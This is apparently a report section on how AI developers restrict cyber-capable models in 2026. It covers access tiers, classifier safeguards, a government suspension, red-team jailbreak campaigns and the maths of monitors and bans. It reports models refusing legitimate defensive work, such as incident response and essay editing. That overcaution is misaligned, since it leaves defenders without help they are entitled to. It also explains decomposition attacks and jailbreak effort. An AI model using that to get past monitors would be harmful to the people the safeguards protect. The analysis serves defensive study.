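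OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive than GPT-5.5, and did not intend it to be much more capable. Criminals who can't pass an identity check may try to steal the account of someone who has passed one. From 1 June, individuals who used the most permissive models had to turn on phishing-resistant login protection. Organisations could instead attest that their own login systems had this protection.

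#### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

In August, OpenAI reorganised access for defenders into two Daybreak tiers, Blue for its general models and Red for specialised ones, beginning with GPT-5.6-Cyber. Unlike its predecessor, GPT-5.6-Cyber had extra training to make it better at some kinds of attack work, including finding unknown flaws.

OpenAI measured how often its models completed requests for advanced work, such as chaining exploits or bypassing a login, under different access settings. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, which leaves the model's own refusals in place. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive model of the spring, completed 57.3%, and security researchers had complained about its refusals. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

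In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a tool that reads a browser's protected cookies on a Mac. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered the request, while GPT-5.5-Cyber and both settings of GPT-5.6 Sol refused. A thief can use cookies to get into someone's accounts without a password, and in May OpenAI had listed credential theft among the activities it blocked even for trusted users. A tester may have a legitimate use for such a tool, so preventing theft in Daybreak Red depends heavily on users keeping their promises and on OpenAI noticing if they don't.

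The table summarises the tiers from February to August.

| Level of access | Who qualifies | What OpenAI checks | What it unlocks | What stays forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Access pilot (February) | Individuals and company teams | Identity; companies apply through a representative | Fewer blocks on dual-use work | Stealing data; making or deploying malware; destructive or unauthorised testing |
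| GPT-5.4-Cyber (April) | Vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers | Further proof of working in defence | Fewer refusals; analysis of compiled software | Anything against OpenAI's usage policies |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access (May) | Verified defenders | Identity and account security | Code review, malware analysis, demonstrations of known flaws | Stealing credentials; hiding or persisting in a system; deploying malware; attacking third parties |
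| GPT-5.5-Cyber (May) | Defenders of critical infrastructure | Stronger verification and account controls | Authorised penetration testing and red-teaming | The same activities as for GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access |
| Daybreak Blue (August) | Approved individuals and organisations | Identity, account security, approved uses and legal attestations | GPT-5.6 Sol without its outer screening | Unauthorised work; the model also refuses most advanced attack requests |
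| Daybreak Red (August) | Approved teams doing advanced vulnerability research, exploit development or red-teaming | The same checks as for Blue, after a request for Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Unauthorised work |

From 1 September, OpenAI also required individual Daybreak users to have hardware security keys, which are small physical devices for logging in. It continues to monitor Daybreak accounts.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, reported that the first testers of Astra's full cyber capabilities included the US government, organisations that protect critical infrastructure and companies already in the trusted access programme. OpenAI declined to name the organisations, so outsiders can't judge whether it applied the objective criteria it promised in April.

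By 3 September, Daybreak had grown to thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). OpenAI also committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, with water utilities, local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers among its priorities. Those groups often lack the money and staff to use such tools, even when they qualify for access.

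### Project Glasswing and a model with two names

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began with a much more closed system. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking skills, and Project Glasswing, a programme that let selected organisations use the model for defence. Anthropic named eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Cisco. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly following Anthropic's lead in restricting access to powerful cybersecurity AI* reported that Anthropic had ruled out a public release of Mythos Preview and said that models of its class could not be released until there were adequate safeguards.

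An individual tester with a valid ID could apply to OpenAI, but had no such route into Glasswing. Anthropic gave the model to partners whose software runs on so many machines that repairing one flaw could protect a great many people. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic added about 150 organisations on 2 June, subject to its security requirements.

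A week later, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5 went to Glasswing partners without the cyber safeguards. When Fable's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it, and the user receives a notice. Anthropic also planned to give some biologists Fable with its biology and chemistry safeguards removed but its cyber safeguards in place, which would let it approve users for one dangerous field without giving them access to the others.

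Anthropic reported that the fallback to Opus occurred in fewer than 5% of Fable sessions. This is an average for all users, most of whom presumably weren't doing security work. A penetration tester could trigger the fallback in nearly every session without raising the average much.

The company also began to keep all traffic on these models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers and from other companies' platforms. It promised not to train new models on the data. It wanted to find new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests, and it accepted that the policy would be somewhat unpopular with customers. Like OpenAI's limits on Zero Data Retention, the policy requires users to give up some privacy in exchange for access, but Anthropic applied it to Fable's ordinary users as well as to Glasswing partners.

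### Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

Two weeks after the Glasswing announcement, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg relied on documents it had seen and one anonymous source who feared reprisal. The group had used the model regularly, though reportedly not for cybersecurity, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026).

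Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a third-party vendor's environment. Tech Brew (2026) reported that the company had "no evidence" of any effect on its own systems. Anthropic thus confirmed an investigation but not the group's whole story. Fortune's *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also treats the access as reported rather than established.

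If the story is right, the group reached the model through a business that Anthropic had trusted, without fooling an identity check or jailbreaking the model. A short list of approved users does not prevent this, because contractors and their systems may also have access. The known consequences were mild, since the group apparently wasn't interested in hacking. But an intelligence service could get access the same way and would have no reason to disclose it.

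### The June 2026 suspension

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out, Anthropic received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

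The order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Even a photo of an ID might not have been enough, since many IDs, such as driving licences, don't establish nationality. Anthropic's other models remained available.

#### What prompted the order

Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable. It wrote that a demonstration of the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find.

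Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers found the technique, which got Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic's first statement had not mentioned that code. The company then tested other models and found that many less capable ones could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and models from OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

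Anthropic's main defence was that the technique had reached only its "safety margin". It deliberately sets Fable's classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as well as ambiguous and dangerous ones, so a jailbreak that gets slightly past them may obtain only low-risk help. A jailbreak that unlocked a dangerous skill would be more serious, and a universal jailbreak would be the most serious. No one had found a universal jailbreak for Fable at that point, though Anthropic expected that someone eventually would.

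If Anthropic's tests are right, removing Fable from the market denied attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. But Anthropic's product was at stake, and the government published little about its evidence. Homeland Security Newswire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, a commentary critical of the order, cites reports that unauthorised access to restricted models was a second reason for it. That would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Approved users of Mythos 5 already had it without the cyber safeguards, so a jailbreak of Fable gave little reason to cut them off.

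#### How access returned

On 26 June, the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the number at over 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, almost three weeks after the order. Approved foreign partners waited longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still negotiating their access with the government when it announced Fable's return.

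Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It admitted that the classifier would also interrupt harmless coding and debugging more often. The government's concern therefore led to more false alarms for programmers around the world, even though the blocked help was, by Anthropic's own account, already available from other models.

The company also offered the government earlier access to its most powerful models and their safeguards, so that officials could test both before release. It began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Under the draft, severity depends on how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's finding would score low on the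 first factor if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right.

Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. It argued that a general rule of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases of frontier models. This is a strong argument against such a rule, because Anthropic and its competitors all expect some jailbreaks to succeed. Officials would still need to decide what to do in the first days after a report, before anyone has established how serious the jailbreak is.

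### Defenders who get refused

Security workers who lack special access have the more routine complaint that safeguards block legitimate defence. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), written for Cisco's security research group Talos, uses its title phrase for the disadvantage this creates for defenders. If a model refuses to help decode a piece of malware, an analyst must do it by hand, and during an attack that delay helps the intruder. Attackers avoid the problem by choosing a model that doesn't refuse them. Bianco advises security teams to track how often their models refuse and to have another model ready.

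His main case is Hugging Face's response to the July attack by OpenAI's models. The company's usual commercial model refused to help it investigate, so it switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that anyone can download and run without the developer's filters. The switch delayed its response. Forlini says the models that refused were Anthropic's, while Schneier, in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, says that both Anthropic's and OpenAI's were unavailable.

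This was a serious false alarm, because the user was the victim of an attack and was trying to understand it. Hugging Face was unusually well placed to cope because its business includes hosting open-weight models. A hospital or a small bank would find it much harder to set one up during an emergency. Bianco isn't strictly an outsider, however. His employer, Cisco, is a Glasswing launch partner and also works with OpenAI, so it has access that many of the defenders he describes lack.

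Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, reported that Fable 5 refused to edit his essay about the Hugging Face attack because of its subject and moved him to a less capable model. This was a much smaller problem for him than the refusal was for Hugging Face, since the less capable model could presumably still correct his prose. But editing an opinion article does not help an attacker, so the refusal shows that the classifier could block harmless work because it concerned cybersecurity.

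He also suspected, without offering evidence, that Hugging Face lacked special access because of its French origins. OpenAI's published criteria for Trusted Access and Daybreak don't exclude foreign companies, although the June order showed that nationality can suddenly matter.

#### The developers' reply

Both companies admit that their safeguards stop legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI repeated its earlier warnings about this before Astra's release. It expected the launch safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted, including for agents running long tasks. It planned to reduce the interruptions over time and to open Astra's advanced cyber functions to more defenders through Daybreak.

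Anthropic defends the false alarms as necessary for offering Fable to everyone. A wide safety margin frustrates some users, but it lets the company release the model's other abilities without waiting for a more precise classifier. This is a reasonable answer to Schneier, who lost access to a better editor for an afternoon. It is less convincing for incident response, where Anthropic blocks the work the customer most needs.

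Trusted access could solve that problem for organisations that obtain it before an attack. A company that first applies during an attack must prove who it is and what it is authorised to do, while it may not know which of its accounts the intruder controls. The developer also has reason to be careful, because an intruder inside the company could make the same request.

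## Why blocking requests does not remove the capability

The argument that restrictions leave a model's hacking skill intact has four steps:

1. The skill sits in the model's parameters, and a filter around the model doesn't change them.
2. Finding a flaw to repair it takes the same skill as finding it to exploit it, so a developer can't keep one and delete the other.
3. The text of a request often doesn't show which of the two the user has in mind.
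4. A user can divide a harmful project into requests that each look harmless.

If every step of this argument is right, a company that sells a good coding model can make it harder for criminals to get help but can't stop them from getting it. Some steps are better supported than others, and the claim about a single shared skill is only partly true.

### Capability and access

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between constraining access to a capability, removing it after the main training, and preventing it from developing. Filters, rerouting, account bans and identity checks all constrain access. Refusal training is harder to classify because it changes the model's parameters, but it mostly changes how the model responds and leaves the skill in place. OpenAI made GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly by training GPT-5.5 to be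 more permissive, which would have achieved little if the earlier refusal training had erased the capability.

The clearest evidence that blocking requests does not remove the capability comes from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with and without cyber safeguards. *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release*, a blog post by the software company Box, reports figures from Anthropic's launch chart for a test of attacking flaws in the Firefox browser. Mythos 5 succeeded 88.4% of the time, while Fable 5 scored zero because of the classifiers in front of the model.

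For someone who has only Fable and asks it plainly, a score of zero means that the capability is absent in practice. The skill remains in the parameters, which doesn't by itself make the restriction weak, but the protection depends on the classifiers and on limiting access to the unrestricted version. Someone who gets past the classifiers, or reaches the unrestricted version through a careless contractor, has the full skill without training anything. The score also reflects only how Fable handled a set of test tasks, and doesn't measure how well its classifiers resist someone trying to deceive them.

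### Finding flaws and exploiting them

If repairing programs and attacking them draw on the same skill, a model should get better at attacking programs as it gets better at programming, even if nobody trains it to attack.

In *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic says that it intentionally avoided training the model, released in July 2026, on cyber tasks, as it had with Opus 4.8. The company says the model still improved substantially on them because it had become more capable in general. Anthropic gave the same explanation for the cyber skills of its smaller Sonnet 5. According to The Decoder, the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, sees attack skills increasingly emerging as a by-product of progress in autonomy and programming.

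Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 gives results with the safeguards turned off.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects in which the model found a flaw (share of targets) | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Complete exploits in the same test | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Working exploits from known Firefox crashes (share of 250 trials) | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| Complete exploits of known flaws in Chrome's V8 component | 2 | 99 | 132 |
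| Multi-stage operations in a simulated network (share completed) | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 was almost exactly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but much worse at turning them into complete exploits, so the two skills are partly separate. They are still related, because Opus 5 produced six times as many working Firefox exploits as its predecessor without any targeted training. The Firefox test was easier than attacking a real browser, because Anthropic removed the browser's sandbox and other protective layers.

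The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5 on simulated company networks and found it about as capable as Mythos 5, despite its weaker exploit writing. On one network, it completed the full attack in eight of ten attempts. The networks contained outdated software, configuration mistakes and reused passwords, which an intruder can exploit without inventing new attacks. They had no active defenders, and the model started inside them. The institute concluded that Opus 5 could attack small, weakly secured business networks once it had gained access to them.

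Anthropic based a new boundary on the gap between finding flaws and exploiting them. Opus 5 may search source code for flaws for any user, but its classifiers block penetration testing, exploit writing and searches for flaws in compiled programs. The reasoning is that people who maintain a program have its source code, while an outsider attacking a commercial product often has only the compiled version. Anthropic expected the classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable's. In its tests, they still caught nearly the same share of the kinds of request that Anthropic continued to treat as harmful.

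The boundary works less well for open-source software, because anyone can read the source code. A maintainer and a thief get the same help finding a flaw in it. The thief must still write the exploit alone or with another tool, which is a real obstacle, but a smaller one than having to find the flaw as well.

### Rules based on topic or stated intent

A developer still has to decide which requests to refuse. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) argue that neither banning dangerous topics nor considering what users say they want is a good enough way to decide. Most of these researchers work at Irregular, the lab that also tested GPT-5.3-Codex.

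In one test, three leading models each received two requests to collect files likely to contain passwords from a company's cloud storage and then delete the logs. The requests differed only in their introductions. All three models refused the one with an explicitly malicious introduction and complied with the other, although the effect on the company's files would be the same. A rule based on stated intent therefore stops only criminals who reveal their intent.

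Topic bans block defensive work and miss harmful requests that hardly mention security. One such request in the paper looks like routine maintenance of a hospital's backup power system but includes a change that could delay emergency power and lead to deaths.

More detailed classifications of attacks don't solve the problem either. Linder and colleagues compared two requests for ways to make a program start automatically, one on a Windows computer and one on a Cisco network device. Three standard frameworks for describing attacks put both requests in the same category. But system administrators often need to do this on Windows, where antivirus software can probably detect misuse. On the Cisco device, honest users ask for this less often, doing it takes more expertise, and misuse is harder to detect.

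#### The five dimensions

Linder and colleagues propose rating the technical content of each request and ignoring the user's explanation of it. To develop the ratings, they asked security experts to write harmless, dual-use and malicious requests. The experts then looked for pairs of requests with identical ratings that seemed to deserve different answers. They added or revised rating dimensions until they found no more obvious counterexamples, which left them with five dimensions.

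| Dimension | What it measures | Lowest and highest ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive Action Contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | Almost none; nearly all |
| Offensive Risk | The likely and possible harm, assuming the user is an attacker | Negligible; catastrophic |
| Technical Complexity | The expertise needed to do what the model does | Non-expert; ten or more years' experience |
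| Defensive Benefit | How much the answer could improve someone's security | Negligible; essential |
| Expected Frequency for Legitimate Users | How often honest users make such a request | Almost never; routinely |

An answer is more useful to an attacker the more it raises a harmful act's chance of success and the more damage that act would do. The model's contribution and the task's complexity together give an estimate of how much the answer raises the chance of success, because a model that does most of a difficult job adds more than one that explains something a novice could look up. The value to defenders depends on how much one answer helps and how many people need it. Complexity matters here too, since expert help is most valuable to defenders who aren't experts.

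The experts judged that complying with the cloud storage request would carry out core parts of a theft that could do moderate harm. They also judged that the work was technically fairly simple and had limited defensive value, and that honest users would rarely ask for it. These ratings don't depend on how the user introduces the request, so a policy based on them would treat both versions the same way.

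The framework doesn't determine that answer. Linder and colleagues sketch three policies of differing strictness. The strictest allows only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. It would block requests to strengthen the settings that direct internet traffic to a company's servers, because mistakes or misuse could do moderate harm. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that this policy would block many useful requests. A looser one would allow that task and some riskier ones.

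The framework from Linder and colleagues is a better basis for rules than the user's explanation, but the evidence for it consists of examples that experts rated by hand. Linder and colleagues leave automatic rating to future work. The experts sometimes disagreed about how much expertise a task required, and Linder and colleagues describe the ratings of how often honest users make a request as highly subjective. The framework also doesn't reveal the user's intent. An unusual request is only weak evidence of malice, because plenty of legitimate maintenance requests are unusual too. Linder and colleagues call their approach "necessary but not sufficient", mainly because it rates one request at a time.

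### Dividing a project into harmless parts

Altman's bank request describes an entire crime in one sentence. Someone planning the same theft could instead separately ask a model to explain the layout of an international payment message, write a program that fills in a template, and check a login page for mistakes. The answers would cover only part of the theft, but programmers at banks are paid to do all of these things, so no sensible rule would block any one of the requests on its own.

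*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a benchmark for studying this problem in AI agents, made up of 253 harmful tasks that a language model divided into an average of six smaller tasks each. To check that the smaller tasks looked harmless, three safety models examined each one without seeing the rest, and people reviewed a sample of 150. According to the paper, division works because the harm appears when an instruction combines a neutral ability, such as copying files, with a piece of information, such as the name of a folder. The division keeps the two apart.

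Dividing a project also makes the attacker's job harder, because planning the pieces and combining the answers takes some of the expertise that the attacker wanted from the model. In *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), a weaker model did the planning and assembly while a stronger one answered the questions. This produced more misuse than asking directly, but the gain on cybersecurity questions was modest and smaller than on biology questions. But those tests used questions and answers. A coding agent can also carry out each piece of work, which should make the pieces more useful and easier to assemble.

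In the safety document for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI called this risk "mosaic decomposition", described it as under-studied, and accepted that criminals might get some help from answers to requests it classed as low-risk. The model is trained to answer those requests in full, so stronger refusals for high-risk requests wouldn't prevent this.

The obvious defence is to consider requests together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) explains that this can work if a service correctly groups all the requests that belong to one attack, because it can then track what it has revealed and withhold the last necessary piece. But an attacker can spread the requests over accounts the service cannot connect. Grouping requests too broadly is also a problem. If forty consultants at a security firm share an account, their unrelated jobs may together resemble one large attack.

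A service can be more suspicious of new accounts if honest users keep stable ones. But if honest users also arrive through new accounts that look just like the attacker's, the service has to treat both alike, and any increase in protection means blocking more innocent people. A better language model can't fix this, because the service lacks information about who sent the requests.

### Illustration: rare attackers and false alarms

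The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 sessions in a month, and 100 of them are malicious. Its monitor catches 80% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones.

- Malicious sessions caught: 100 × 0.80 = 80
- Malicious sessions missed: 20
- Innocent sessions flagged: 999,900 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

About one in 126 flagged sessions is malicious, a precision of 0.8%. Reviewing each flagged session by hand for ten minutes would take nearly 1,700 hours in total. A developer that banned every flagged user would ban about 125 innocent people for each attacker.

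If the same monitor handled 10,000 sessions, 100 of them malicious, it would flag 80 attackers and 99 innocent users, for a precision of 45%. Its precision is lower in the larger case because attackers are much rarer there, not because the monitor is especially bad. A precision figure from a test set full of attacks can therefore mislead readers about how the monitor will perform on ordinary traffic. For half of the flags in the larger case to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 12,500.

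A second check would make the flags more accurate but miss more attacks. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, it would confirm 64 of the 80 malicious sessions and wrongly confirm only 100 innocent ones, so 39% of the remaining flags would be correct. But the two checks together would miss 36 malicious sessions instead of 20. Assuming independence is also generous, because if one monitor mistakes a penetration tester for an attacker, the other probably will too, especially if both read the same text. Information about the person's job or authorisation would help more than a second check of the wording.

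### Illustration: repeated attempts and bans

*These numbers are also only an illustration.* An attacker has a 0.75% chance of getting past the safeguards on each try, which sounds small. If the tries are independent and the attacker makes 200 of them, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.0075)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78, or 78%.

The figure is close to one that OpenAI published for its own monitor, which the UK AI Security Institute tested with up to 200 tries. A constant chance per try is a simplification. Retrying helps less with difficult requests if some requests usually work and others never do, and it helps more if the attacker learns from failure.

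Now suppose that each failed try also carries a 2% chance of a ban. Each try can then end in one of three ways:

- it succeeds, with a chance of 0.75%;
- it fails and leads to a ban, with a chance of about 1.99%;
- it fails and the attacker can try again, with a chance of about 97.3%.

The attacker's chance of succeeding before a ban is about 0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 1.99), or 27%. The limit of 200 tries makes almost no difference because few accounts last that long. The bans reduce the attacker's chance by about two-thirds, even though the filter is no better at blocking an individual request.

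If the attacker can open five accounts, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 1 − 0.727⁵, or about 80%, which cancels the benefit of the bans. With a 2% chance of a ban after each failure, an account survives 50 failed tries on average, so five accounts allow about 250 in total, more than the original 200.

The developer could ban people more readily. With a 10% chance of a ban after each failure, the attacker would succeed about 7% of the time with one account and 31% with five. But monitors also block honest users by mistake. A security tester with 50 wrongly blocked requests would have a 64% chance of losing the account if each block had a 2% chance of leading to a ban, and would almost certainly lose it if that chance were 10%.

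Filters, bans and identity checks depend on one another. The filter flags the requests that lead to bans, and an identity check makes it harder for a banned user to open new accounts. The check also gives the developer a reason to tolerate more flags from a verified security tester. If any of the three is weak, the others lose much of their value, so it makes little sense to judge a filter by its success rate alone.

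Decomposition weakens this combination because an attacker who asks only for permitted pieces may never have a failed try, and so may never trigger a ban, however strict the rule is. A universal jailbreak also weakens it, because after the first success, later tries have a higher than 0.75% chance of succeeding.

### Removing the skill from the model

If a developer could remove a model's ability to help with cybercrime, it would not need to identify criminals by their requests. To remove that ability, the developer could leave dangerous material out of the training data or try to delete the knowledge after training, which researchers call unlearning.

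The case for filtering training data is easiest to make in biology. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes using a list of suspicious terms to select documents and a trained classifier to decide which of them to remove. The aim was to produce a model that knew much less about biological threats but about as much as usual about everything else. The paper concludes that filtering can prevent a model from acquiring unwanted knowledge.

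Cybersecurity knowledge is harder to separate from ordinary programming than knowledge of dangerous biological viruses, which a coding assistant hardly needs. The assistant has to recognise mistakes in programs, and some of those mistakes are security flaws. Public software fixes also show where the flaws were. A developer could probably remove collections of attack tools and exploit-writing guides without much harm to ordinary programming, but removing everything that teaches a model to notice flaws would probably do more harm. Opus 5's results suggest that exploit writing is the more promising target, since it lagged behind flaw finding, although it still improved greatly without special training.

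*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) studies removing individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents. In principle, this could preserve the useful parts of a page that also contains dangerous ones. But the paper warns that filtering is hard to get right for dual-use information, where developers care more about what a model gives its users than about what it knows. It still considers filtering safer than current safeguards added after training, because those aren't robust. A developer could also train the missing material back in at reasonable cost, while doing so would be expensive for an outsider.

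A related approach is to confine the dangerous knowledge to a small group of parameters during training and remove them before release. According to the protein-model study, this can produce two models, one for the public and one that keeps the dual-use capability for trusted users. This would give real protection against jailbreaks of the public model, because it would no longer have the capability. But defenders would still need the complete model, so the developer would again have to decide who could use it and prevent others from stealing it.

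These biological studies can't show what a coding model would lose from filtering. The protein study measures the effect of filtering partly by how much computing it takes to recover the capability through further training.

#### Anthropic's attempt with Opus 4.7

Anthropic said that while training Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, it had experimented with efforts to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning to weaken them more than its other skills. Opus 4.7 still did better than Opus 4.6 on a range of benchmarks, and The Decoder described its improvement in coding as a big leap.

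There was therefore no obvious loss of coding ability. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by thezvi, summarised the model's cyber ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6, so there was no obvious loss there either. Anthropic may have succeeded in holding back this one skill while the others advanced, or the experiment may have had little effect. Telling which is true would require comparing Opus 4.7 with the same model trained without the reduction. Anthropic also released the model with safeguards to detect and block high-risk cyber requests, so it did not rely on the experiment alone.

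The results for Opus 5 are less encouraging. Anthropic avoided training it on cyber tasks, but its cyber skills still rose sharply, and it set new records on several coding tests. Avoiding special training is a weaker measure than actively reducing a skill, so this doesn't prove that removal is impossible. But neither model's results show that a developer has removed most of the hacking skill from a leading coding model while keeping its ability to program. Coding ability appears to have suffered little so far because the developers have not clearly removed much of the hacking skill.

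### Cutting harm without a guarantee

An imperfect safeguard can still be worthwhile. In the Bangladesh Bank theft, checks at other banks missed some payment orders but saved most of the money. In the illustration, bans reduce the success rate of an attacker with one account from 78% to 27%. Some attackers will give up, and even those who eventually succeed spend more time and risk leaving evidence.

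Restrictions may reduce harm less than they reduce successful attempts. Linder and colleagues point out that a small fraction of cyberattacks does a disproportionate share of the damage, and that the most capable attackers can adapt tools or develop their own. These attackers are also the most likely to find a jailbreak or split a project into harmless pieces. If restrictions stopped nine-tenths of attempted misuse, but mostly by beginners, the worst attacks could continue much as before.

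This objection is serious if the aim is to prevent the worst attack. The danger behind OpenAI's High threshold is a larger volume of existing kinds of attack, and the objection is weaker there because delays and lost accounts slow down even skilled groups. OpenAI says its safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex are meant to "impede and disrupt" attackers. That aim is more modest than Altman's promise to block cybercrime, and the restrictions have a better chance of meeting it.

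## What tests of the safeguards have measured

Before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI checked its monitor against a fixed set of examples and had red-teamers spend thousands of hours trying to get past it. OpenAI also let the UK AI Security Institute try, and the institute succeeded in about ten hours. These tests measured different things, and none gives a failure rate for the safeguards as a whole.

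### The monitor's mistakes

OpenAI set the monitor's first tier, the topic check, to catch at least 90% of cyber-related content and published no precision figure for it. Precision matters less here because a false alarm only sends harmless text to the second tier for closer review.

The second tier, the safety reasoner, has the harder task of identifying high-risk dual-use content and harmful actions. OpenAI tested it on examples that cybersecurity experts had labelled by hand.

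| What the safety reasoner read | Recall | Precision | Correct flags per 100 | False alarms per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% | 37 | 63 |
| The model's responses | 88.8% | 24.1% | 24 | 76 |

The reasoner missed about 22 of every 100 prompts that it should have flagged, and 11 of every 100 responses. For every 100 responses in the two higher-risk classes, it correctly flagged 89 and wrongly flagged about 280 others that belonged in neither class. Even a correct flag doesn't show that the user is a criminal, because high-risk dual-use content counted as something to flag, and penetration testers working with the system owner's permission produce a lot of it.

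OpenAI deliberately chose hard examples, so these figures don't represent ordinary traffic. Some were successful jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. Others fell near the line between low-risk and high-risk dual use. The monitor's recall on everyday misuse, such as plain requests for malware, is probably higher than the table shows.

The monitor's precision on ordinary traffic could be higher or lower. Most harmless requests are much easier to recognise than these borderline ones, which means fewer false alarms. But attacks are much rarer, and that alone can push precision below 1%, as in the earlier illustration with a million sessions. Calculating the precision would require knowing what share of ordinary harmless requests the monitor flags, which OpenAI did not publish with these results.

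The hard examples are a better guide to how the monitor would handle a careful attacker, who has good reason to make requests look borderline. But the examples are fixed, so they don't test how the monitor handles an attacker who adapts to it.

### Two red-team campaigns

Red-teamers attacked the safety reasoner in two campaigns between December 2025 and January 2026. They worked with GPT-5.2 Thinking at first and GPT-5.2-Codex by the end. During the campaigns, the reasoner blocked anything it placed in the two higher-risk classes.

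In the first campaign, red-teamers looked for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI gave them six prompts that should not get an answer. A jailbreak counted as complete if it consistently produced prohibited content on all six, and partial if it did so on at least four. They spent 1,375 hours and submitted 21 candidates. GPT-5.2 Thinking graded 6 of these as complete and 14 as partial.

That is one complete jailbreak for every 229 hours of work, but the groups varied widely in skill. OpenAI observed that the more skilled groups found universal jailbreaks sooner, while less skilled groups spent longer and reported none. An expert would therefore probably need much less than 229 hours, and many other people would probably never succeed. Six prompts is also a small test of universality, since a jailbreak that works on all of them might fail on another.

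The second campaign tested whether the reasoner applied OpenAI's policy correctly. Red-teamers spent 2,151 hours looking for prompts and responses that it should have blocked but hadn't. They submitted 279 reports, each of which counted only if two expert labellers agreed with it. The experts confirmed 132, or about one for every 16 hours of work. The reasoner may have been right in some of the other 147 cases, while in others the experts may only have disagreed about what the policy prohibits.

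OpenAI didn't report how many attempts the monitor blocked, so neither campaign yields a failure rate. The campaigns do show that the monitor had many gaps, and roughly how much work it took to find them. OpenAI concluded that the reasoner "still requires iterative hardening", but that getting past it took a high level of effort.

### The UK AI Security Institute's ten hours

The institute's result makes the claim about effort harder to accept. The institute tested GPT-5.3-Codex itself, with the safety reasoner blocking both higher-risk classes. After about ten hours of manual work, it had a universal jailbreak that scored 0.778 pass@200 on a set of prohibited cyber requests supplied by OpenAI.

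Pass@200 is the share of requests for which at least one of 200 tries succeeds. A request that fails 199 times and then works once counts as a success. The institute's jailbreak therefore worked at least once on about 78% of the requests, but its success rate per try could be under 1%, as in the earlier illustration, or far higher if most requests worked almost immediately and the rest never did. The score matches the monitor's 77.8% recall on prompts, but this is presumably a coincidence because the two numbers measure different things.

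Account bans make retrying much harder, but OpenAI doesn't mention them in its description of the test. The result therefore probably overstates what one person with one account could get.

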